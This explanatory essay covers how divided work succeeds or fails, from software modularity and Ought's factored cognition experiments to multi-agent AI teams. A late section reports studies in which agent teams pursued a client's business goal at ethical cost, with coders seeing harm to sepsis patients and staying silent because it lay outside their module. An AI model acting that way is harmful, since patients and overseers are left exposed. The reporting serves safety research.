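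The mirroring hypothesis is the claim that people whose parts of a project depend on each other also have ties to each other, such as regular contact or a common employer. This arrangement saves effort, because people talk mostly where problems are likely to arise. The hypothesis predicts that a loose community of volunteers will write programs with fewer connections between the parts than a close team in one office will.

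### Measuring how far a change can spread

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested that prediction in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* using a measure called propagation cost. It is the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files.

Suppose a shop's program has four files. Menu and Order both use Price, and Price uses Tax.

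| File that someone changes | Files that the change could affect | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Menu | 1 |
| Order | Order | 1 |
| Price | Price, Menu, Order | 3 |
| Tax | Tax, Price, Menu, Order | 4 |

With N files, there are N² pairs to consider, so

propagation cost = (1 + 1 + 3 + 4) / 4² = 9/16 ≈ 56%

For large programs, the researchers make a grid with a 1 wherever one file calls on another. Multiplying the grid by itself shows the chains of two steps, such as the one from Menu to Tax. Multiplying the result by the original grid shows the chains of three, and so on.

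Now suppose a programmer makes Tax look something up in Menu. Menu, Price and Tax then form a loop, so a change to any of them could affect all four files, and the propagation cost rises to 13/16, or 81%. The programmer may notice only that Tax now works. Small local decisions like this can make a program's files more dependent on one another without anyone intending it.

The measure counts only one kind of connection, and it treats an unlikely problem the same as a nearly certain one.

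MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin had first used propagation cost in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) to compare the operating system Linux with Mozilla. Volunteers in many countries had written Linux, while Mozilla began as Netscape's commercial browser, whose code the company released in 1998. A change to a file could affect about 17% of the files in the first public version of Mozilla, compared with about 5% in a version of Linux of similar size. Later in 1998, a team redesigned Mozilla to make it easier for outsiders to work on, and its propagation cost fell below 3%, lower than in a comparable version of Linux.

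The first comparison fits the mirroring hypothesis, but the redesign fits it less well. As Colfer and Baldwin note, a close-knit team at Netscape produced the modular version by working against its own habits. Its members also had the whole program in front of them, so they could see which connections to cut.

The 2012 study compared more products. When the researchers couldn't get a company's current code, they used the first public release of a program that had started inside a company, or one that a small team had written.

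| Product | Open project (number of contributors) | Propagation cost | Product of a close-knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial software | GnuCash (138) | 8% | MyBooks | 47% |
| Word processor | AbiWord (160) | 8% | StarWriter | 42% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric (19) | 24% | StarCalc | 54% |
| Operating system | Linux, two versions (228 and 515) | 7% each | Solaris; XNU | 23%; 25% |
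| Database | MySQL (60) | 11% | Berkeley DB | 43% |

The open project had the lower propagation cost in all five product types. If each kind of organisation were equally likely to have the lower figure, the chance of this would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Gnumeric had by far the fewest contributors of the open projects and the highest propagation cost among them, which also fits the pattern. The arrangement of connections mattered more than their number, since Gnumeric's files had slightly more direct connections than StarCalc's but still a lower propagation cost.

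The comparison can't show that loose organisation causes modular design. MacCormack and colleagues included only large, widely used open projects, because many others consist of one or two people. Volunteers may have stayed away from programs that were too tangled to work on, as they did from Mozilla before its redesign. If so, modular design makes a loose community possible, and the comparison leaves out the open projects that failed to attract volunteers because they weren't modular.

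### Where the mirror breaks

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of how the structure of a product relates to the structure of the organisation that makes it. Of the 50 that looked for a match between the two in companies and industries, 70% found one and another 22% found a partial match. Among 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of them in software, 56% found no match.

This appears to contradict the results for Linux and the other open projects because the studies measured different things. The propagation figures describe how connected a whole program is. Most of the studies in the review examined whether people who work on connected parts are also in contact with each other. In open projects they often aren't, because core developers work all over the program and groups form around a problem and then dissolve.

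Programmers can coordinate without constant discussion because they can inspect the current code, change it, run it and see what happens. Researchers call this coordination through the work itself stigmergy, a term that also describes how ants respond to the trails other ants leave. According to Colfer and Baldwin, it works only when people can choose their best action without exchanging information. It also requires each person to see the state of the work, which context-limited workers can't do.

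A later review, Leo's *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization* (2019), found that support for the hypothesis was still inconsistent and that researchers did not agree on how to explain the exceptions.

### Adding people to a late project

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop their own work to train the newcomers, someone has to divide the work again, and there are more people to keep informed. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

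Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and the evidence is mixed. In a 1989 simulation by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. *Task Interdependence in Software Teams* (Souza et al., 2026) describes how connections between parts of the code increase the need for coordination, the mechanism behind Brooks's law.

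Studies of open-source records disagree about whether larger teams get less done per person. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that when the number of active contributors doubled, output rose by a factor of about 2.5. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per person fell as teams grew. The second result seems more relevant to the burden of coordination, because more people join a project when there is a lot to do, which can make them look responsible for a burst of activity. Neither study tested what happens when a manager adds people to a late project.

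A tree of fifty workers has only 49 links, one between each worker below the root and its parent, so it avoids the growth in communicating pairs that worried Brooks. But it also leaves out any other links that turn out to be needed to solve the problem.

### Hiding information on purpose

Software engineers have also argued about whether programmers should see the details of every part of a program. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed information hiding, in which each part of a program hides one design decision from the other parts. One part might contain the method for storing dates, and programmers working on other parts would learn only how to request a date. Because they can't rely on details they don't know, the programmer responsible for that part can change the method freely.

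Brooks at first thought this was dangerous. On OS/360, every programmer received the documentation for the whole system, partly because that exposed mistakes in the interfaces. But in the 1995 edition of his book, Brooks wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong. This may be software's best argument for limited context, since Brooks had run a huge project the other way. However, Parnas wanted to hide the internals of other parts from programmers, not the purpose of the program. The method also depends on someone choosing good interfaces.

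In ten of the studies that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed, firms organised themselves around separate parts before they knew how those parts affected one another, and performed poorly. Chrysler once gave a supplier a written specification for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood some of it, the design failed, and the two companies had to start again, this time with meetings and daily phone calls.

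In twenty other studies, companies also learned about parts of the product they didn't make, and all of them did well. Colfer and Baldwin warn that researchers like to study successful firms, so companies that tried this and failed may be missing from the sample. The pattern is still plausible, because whoever joins the parts needs to notice connections that the specifications left out.

Linux combines small contributions with this kind of oversight. Contributors send changes to the maintainer of one part of the system, who passes the good ones upwards until they reach Linus Torvalds, who started the project. This closely resembles a tree of sub-questions, except that each change comes with an explanation, the discussion is public, and every maintainer can read all the code. Torvalds also defends the system's most important interface himself, by insisting that no change may break programs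 that already run on Linux.

Under the Linux project's rules, a developer who changes an internal interface must also repair every part of the system that uses it. The developer may have set out to fix only one file, but must be able to find and understand code that other people wrote throughout the system.

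## Direct tests with workers who see only a piece

A Linux developer can search all the code before changing one file. A few researchers have removed this kind of advantage by limiting how long people or AI models could work on a problem, or how much of it they could read. Their results depend heavily on who worked out how to divide the task.

### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with a problem, then left their code and notes for someone who had not seen any of the work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of two or more positive whole numbers. The organisers expected such problems to take one of these programmers 20 to 90 minutes alone.

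The 103 volunteers solved four of the 40 problems they began and worked for 48 hours in total. That averages 72 minutes per problem, which might have been enough for one person, but the players spread their time unevenly. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The answer to one unsolved problem was off by 0.00000001.

In the longest chain, 41 people spent nearly seven hours in total on one problem. They made good progress, but one line of the program handled a number's first digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Each player had only ten minutes, which was too short to understand such a large program and also search it for a mistake. Ought noted that players who inherit code from strangers can't be confident that it has no bugs.

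Players developed some habits that helped. They labeled their notes, for example with brackets and strikethrough, so that the next person could tell what to skip, and they wrote down explicit next steps. One player recalled that writing a fast test for prime numbers was a good ten-minute job because it didn't require understanding the whole problem. Sometimes, though, reading ten pages of earlier notes used up the entire turn. Most players needed several attempts to learn to prepare the next person's turn instead of making as much progress as possible in their own.

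The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. They had not run a controlled comparison, and some of the volunteers could not have solved the problems alone either. The relay tested short working times but not a restricted view, because players could read the full problem and everything their predecessors had written.

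### Trees that never finished

Ought's web app Mosaic gave each user a workspace that showed one question in a tree and none of the rest. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people used it in seven one-hour sessions, six of which were spent on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Most sessions allowed 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that took one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, about twelve times as long. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also found that the time limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting the number of characters they could read and write.

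In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the judging of answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and that any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks.

In the new experiments, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about an album review. Two experts had read the review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could read only 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge with the same limits decided which answer to believe. The experts could not lie about quotations from the review.

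These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. Ought then had the two experts agree to follow a single branch and concede the rest.

Ought had also hoped that good ways of dividing questions would emerge as people played. The navigation crew on the *Palau* had found a new division of labour this way after the ship's gyrocompass failed. But the strategies that Ought's participants found mostly suited the rules of this game, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on the problem full-time. As of October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

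### Judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) then tested a simpler version in which nobody had to work out how to divide the task during the game. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and wrote an argument for the claim using sub-claims, each supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

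The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. For the longer arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose the cut-off for passing a step after seeing the results, and other reasonable settings gave accuracy as low as 55%.

Many true claims may have failed because every step had to pass. The longer arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If each step of a true claim's argument passes 81% of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument passes about 41% of the time (0.81^4.2), close to the 42% of true claims that the judges accepted.

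Some evidence also couldn't be conveyed to the judge in a short quotation. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The review calls them "kids" and "brats", which seems to support the claim, but details elsewhere show that they are older, such as that one has finished college. Under a looser setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that a piece of evidence was missing.

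Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a research assistant. It later explained that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the method. When an experiment failed, Ought could not tell whether the method was at fault or the task was a poor test of it, and the findings seemed brittle. The research therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis.

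Elicit was meant to divide questions in ways that people already understand. In one example, Ought breaks down the question of whether a study was double-blind into whether there was a placebo, and then into whether a given paragraph mentions one. Someone who knows nothing about the study can answer the last question, because researchers have already agreed on what "double-blind" means.

### Articles written by strangers

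Researchers who study crowd work, in which people do small paid jobs online, have had better results with workflows they designed themselves. In 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues built CrowdForge. To write an encyclopedia article, one worker wrote an outline, others each found facts for one heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Readers rated these articles about New York City higher than articles that single workers wrote for similar pay, and about as high as the Simple English Wikipedia's article on the city.

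In the Knowledge Accelerator, which Nathan Hahn, Kittur and others presented in 2016, workers found web pages, copied out useful passages, sorted them into topics and edited the result, and nobody oversaw the whole article. The articles answered everyday questions, such as how to unclog a bath drain, and cost about $100 each. Online reviewers generally preferred them to Google's top results for the same questions, except on travel, where the existing pages were already good.

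This is one of the most encouraging results for factored cognition, because people who each saw only a part produced a coherent text. But the researchers had designed the sequence of jobs, and they recommended showing workers some context before asking them to act. The reviewers also judged how useful the articles seemed, and may not have noticed mistakes. A comparison with one careful writer paid the same $100 would better show what is lost by splitting the work.

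In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six online teams building websites. Fixed workflows helped the workers coordinate, but often stopped them from changing their plans as they learned more about the job. The researchers suggest this may be a fundamental limit of workflows, since all sufficiently complex work needs such changes.

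A tree of sub-questions is more flexible than a fixed workflow, because the parent can ask something new after reading the replies. But a worker lower down can't change the question they are given, even if they realise it is the wrong one, and they may not know enough about the larger task to realise this.

### A million steps without an error

AI models make it practical to ask many workers the same tiny question. This is useful because errors build up over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, a task of s steps succeeds with probability pˢ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

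Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get around this. Their program asks a model for the same step again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose there is only one wrong answer in the running. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first is always (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, so

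chance of choosing the right answer = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1. With k = 3, the odds of reaching the right answer are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1.

Their task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The formula gives these chances of finishing it without a single error:

| Accuracy on one step | No voting | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
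|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | practically 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 98% |

With k = 3 and a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, Meyerson and colleagues' system made every move correctly. It discarded answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step took 18 rounds of voting to settle on the right answer.

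Small steps are essential to this method. If each worker had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the program would have to collect a huge number of answers before the right one could win.

However, the workers had enough context for their task. Each one read the rules, the current position of all the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. They neither saw nor needed the earlier history. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the procedure and the size of the steps, and they present the result as a test of carrying out a plan rather than finding one.

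Voting also corrects only the mistakes workers make in answering the question they are given. If ten people had priced the bus line in the tram example, all ten could have correctly answered "8 million", and the town would still have forgotten the second fleet.

### Steps that most workers get wrong

The voting formula has a second weakness. If a model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting lowers its chance of success on that step to 23% with k = 3 and to 2% with k = 10, and one such step is enough to make a long task fail.

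Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of red and blue checkers have to change places by sliding and jumping. The instructions again contained a winning strategy. The table shows how often the model o4-mini solved the puzzle when each worker made one move.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
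|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

So voting with k = 3, which was enough for a million moves in one puzzle, failed within 195 moves in another. Most of the mistakes were in writing down the new position, not in choosing the move. For example, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker when copying a long row of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help, which would fit the experiments on external representations.

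The right-hand column shows their own method. If repeated answers to one step disagree, the program prompts the model for the next eight moves at once, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. This can work because a model may get a hard step right if it starts earlier. In the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

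The method gives each worker a longer piece of the task, so Pushkin and Abbé conclude that dividing work as finely as possible is a mistake. Even letting GPT-5.2 make any number of moves before a fresh start worked better on the harder puzzles than giving each move to a separate worker. But the extra reliability took more tokens. With o4-mini and 13 checkers, their method used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

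### When nobody supplies the breakdown

In both puzzles, the researchers knew the right breakdown before they started. For an open-ended question, finding it may be most of the work. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may have no suitable breakdown, or one that takes too much computing to find.

In another test, the models had to find the split themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks, and others voted on the proposals, the answers and the way to combine them. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This goes further than the Tower of Hanoi test, but schools have long taught people how to break down multiplication, so the models probably didn't have to discover much.

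Models have become better at dividing tasks. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2 on human examples of how to break down estimation questions, such as how many cells a frog has, and its steps matched a person's only 15% of the time. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide the task. A long text stays outside the model's context, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up and call itself on the pieces. This worked on texts more than ten times as long as the model could otherwise read. With GPT-5, the median improvement was 26% over a method that repeatedly summarises the text, and 13% over the coding agent Claude Code, at similar cost.

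Here the model itself chose how to divide each task. But the tasks were hard mainly because the texts were long, and much of the work on a long text is finding the right passages. The top-level model also knew the question and could go back to any part of the text, much as a worker in Ought's scheme can open a pointer.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines a model that calls itself. Each call opens a new context, and only the most recent context is active. When a call finishes, its answer goes back to the context that made the call. If any call never returns, the whole computation has no result, as with Ought's two-month tree. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how models can learn to work this way.

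### The same breakdown with and without isolation

A system that splits a task and does well may owe its success to the plan, to the isolation of its workers or simply to extra computing. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, separated the first two. They compared three arrangements:

- one agent doing the whole task
- one agent following a planned sequence of sub-tasks, with everything in one context
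- separate workers following the same sequence, each passing a short message to the next

The difference between the last two shows the effect of isolation itself. In 18 comparisons on five sets of tasks, isolation consistently helped when the messages contained nearly everything the next worker needed. When the messages left out something important, isolation helped less or even hurt performance. Weaker models benefited more from isolation, and missing information hurt stronger models more.

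Yu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off at each handoff:

gain = H(M | m) − β × Δ

Here M is everything the previous worker has in its context, and m is the message it sends. H(M | m) measures how much of M the message leaves out, which counts as a benefit because the next worker has less irrelevant text to read. Δ measures how much useful information the next worker loses. The weight β is larger for stronger models, which can find what they need in a long context and so lose more from a shortened one. The formula doesn't include a way to calculate β for a given model, so it is better at explaining results than at predicting them.

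This study comes closer to testing the factored cognition hypothesis than most of the experiments with people, because it changes only what the workers see. The results suggest that isolation mostly helps models that handle long texts badly. The best current models are much stronger than any in the study and would probably gain less from isolation, unless they are also better at working out what the next worker needs to know.

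## Whether findings about people apply to copies of an AI model

Most of the evidence on how groups divide their thinking comes from people, who have moods, and careers and reputations to protect. If these cause most of the failures in human groups, those failures are poor evidence about a tree of AI workers. In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that they are very good evidence, and the discussion that followed covers most of the ways copies of a model might differ from human colleagues.

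### From companies to HCH

Wentworth called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He thought anyone who had spent a few years at a company with more than a dozen people would know how badly people divide up thinking. He deliberately gave one side of the case and warned that his considered view was milder.

He attributes this to a scarcity of good interfaces. Production lines and competitive markets show that some problems divide well, but people rarely find a good division for a problem nobody has divided before, and anyone who could do so reliably would make a lot of money.

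His earlier essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, uses "interface" for anything that translates between two ways of organising the world. One example is a fridge that Donald Norman owned, which had separate controls for the freezer and the fresh food but only one thermostat. One control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air, so each changed both temperatures.

Wentworth also heard a designer and an engineer argue for half an hour about moving one part of a web page to the top. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down, so only the engineer thought everything else had to move. Lawyers, accountants and programmers earn a good living largely by translating between people and complicated systems, which Wentworth takes as a sign of how hard such translation is.

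Wentworth's closest example to factored cognition is a contract that a business owner and a lawyer write together. The owner knows what the contract should achieve, the lawyer knows the law, and neither has the other's knowledge. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. Comparing divided knowledge with one person who has full context is the right comparison, but he bases his expectation on experience and reports no measurements.

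The argument about companies extends easily to HCH. The workers in HCH imitate people, because the proposal relies on human judgement to keep the system safe, so Wentworth expects them to be no better than people at finding interfaces. Ought's relay experiment turned out much as he had predicted. He adds that anyone who relies on this method to make AI safe must divide sub-problems at every level, so a single one that cannot be divided could make the whole method fail.

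A tree could still give a hard sub-problem to one worker with plenty of time and context. But then someone would have to judge a long piece of work, which the division was meant to avoid.

### Replies and answers

One commenter replied that groups achieve things that individuals can't, and gave the example of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, whose sale prices rise roughly in line with their number of employees. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. More importantly, a hundred people have a hundred times as many working hours as one person. The question for factored cognition is whether a group can succeed when no member does a large part of the thinking.

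Wentworth is right about that. In open-source software, for example, 15 people wrote most of Apache's code. Another commenter, who had worked on many engineering teams, agreed that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone. But in his experience they have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

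Other critics said that copies of one person would share the same goals. Economists usually explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, so removing those conflicts might remove most of the inefficiency. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed, and these start-ups still had plenty of coordination problems. He blames the difficulty of assigning credit, or working out whose contribution made a result good or bad. In the tram example, every reply was correct, so if the worker at the top later learned that the advice was bad, that worker would have trouble knowing which question to change.

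A third participant gave an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about what was safe. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the infection risk they had taken and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance. After that, the negotiations mostly stopped. Although the housemates were honest and had similar aims, they still needed a way to tell each other how much risk their actions created.

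*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, another of Wentworth's essays, gives larger cases. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios. An army officer who wanted to reach the marines across the island had to find a pay phone and call through a base in North Carolina. Copies of a model would avoid this kind of problem because they share a language. But Wentworth thinks most coordination problems would disappear if the right two or three people spent a day talking in one room, which workers in a tree can't do.

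Wentworth also expects imitations of people to inherit human habits, such as playing down evidence against their own answers. Critics hoped that a model trained only to do the task would lack most of these habits. Wentworth argued that even well-meaning workers could cause harm, because persuasive replies travel further up the tree whether or not they are true. If one reply in 10,000 is wrong but very convincing, a level with a million workers would produce a hundred such replies.

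One critic replied that labour is not scarce in HCH, so the tree could devote 99% of its effort to checking. Wentworth answered that a person who knows too little to recognise a good answer also knows too little to recognise a good checker. The experiments on demonstrable correctness suggest that the severity of this problem depends on the question, since it is serious for a moral dilemma but barely arises for an anagram.

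Wentworth fully accepted the reply that a company has to teach its way of working to each employee, while a designer can work out a protocol for copies once and reuse it everywhere. He thought that if so much depended on this, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people. There is now some evidence for the reply from models, since Qwen groups did better with written instructions than when they organised themselves. But a protocol can't list in advance the facts that will matter to a new question, even if it tells every worker to state its assumptions.

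### Which human failures copies might escape

The human findings differ in how much they depend on motives and status:

| Finding | Likely main cause | Would copies escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| People make less effort when nobody will know who did what | Motives | Probably |
| A captain disregards a junior's warning about fuel | Status and workload | Only partly, since agents also weaken warnings |
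| Teams keep using old arrangements after a member is replaced | Turnover | Mostly, since a new copy has the same skills |
| Brainstormers lose ideas while they wait to speak | One person speaking at a time | Yes, if they write separately |
| Group members don't mention facts that only they know | Not knowing what others need | No |
| Groups fail to recognise the best answer | Limits on judgement | No |
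| A central person misreads the replies | Limits on combining information | No |

This sorting is partly guesswork, because few of the experiments separated the causes. Diehl and Stroebe did separate them in their research on brainstorming, and found that free riding explained only a small part of the loss. Tests on models support the fifth row most clearly, because groups of language models failed on the hidden-profile tasks in HiddenBench much as people do.

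Behaviour that looks like politeness among colleagues may also persist without differences in status. Teams of language models averaged their expert's answer with everyone else's, although none of the models had a superior to please.

### Leaving safety to someone else

Teams of AI agents with a common goal are a better test of these replies than companies are. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on ten consulting jobs and two programming tasks. In each, a client's business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale.

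Some of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. But without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Shen and colleagues attribute it to agents that considered only their own sub-problem and overlooked constraints on the whole task.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in more detail in *Aligning AI Teams*. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

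Nobody could both stay within the budget and score high on safety, which was measured as the share of sepsis patients that the program treated. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else costs $1,445 per patient, but the budget allows only 14 treatments, which would miss at least half of the cases.

The experiment compared a single agent writing a whole program with a manager dividing it among eight coders. The manager and coders were all copies of one model, knew both goals and could read the shared files, but the coders couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

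A second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So there is no good reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Some coders saw the harm and said nothing because it lay outside their module.

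Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviours account for about 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't control these behaviours, so the behaviours may not have caused the full 84%.

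They did control how the teams worked. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged over the models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

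The gains from the group chat on sepsis and from the safety lead on news were not significant. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either, perhaps because each could still assume that another would act.

These results suggest that AI workers with the same training and goals can still have the problems seen in human offices. The cause may be different, though. Models learn to follow instructions closely, so a model told to write one module may stop there because it is obeying the instruction, rather than because it doesn't care about the rest. The experiments covered only Claude models, and a low score partly reflects a choice to save money rather than a mistake.

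The results also support the reply that Wentworth accepted, because naming a lead and writing a document is a simple protocol that designers can reuse. But the lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file, so the remedy that worked best gave one worker the full context. Even with that remedy, the team did worse than a single agent on the news task.

### Making the same mistakes

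Extra workers help with checking only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the worker. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models in pairs on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

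Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often agree on those too. But models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed with each other more than other models did. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

A made-up example shows how much correlated errors can weaken a check. Suppose two workers answer the same questions, each with three equally likely wrong answers, and an error goes undetected when both give the same wrong answer. If each worker is wrong on 10% of questions, independently of the other, this happens about once in 300 questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3). If the second worker is instead wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it happens on 3% of questions (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6), nine times as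 often.

Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. It often overrated models from its own company most.

They compared different models rather than copies of one. Copies share their training, design and developer, so when a mistake comes from what the model has learned, their errors should be at least as similar as those of different models. A vote among copies can still remove random slips, as it did in the Tower of Hanoi.

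Human checkers often bring different experience to the work, as the senior sailors on the *Palau* did. A designer can make copies of a model differ only by changing what they read or how they are prompted. Two copies that price the bus line from different manufacturers' offers are less likely to share a mistake than two that read the same page.
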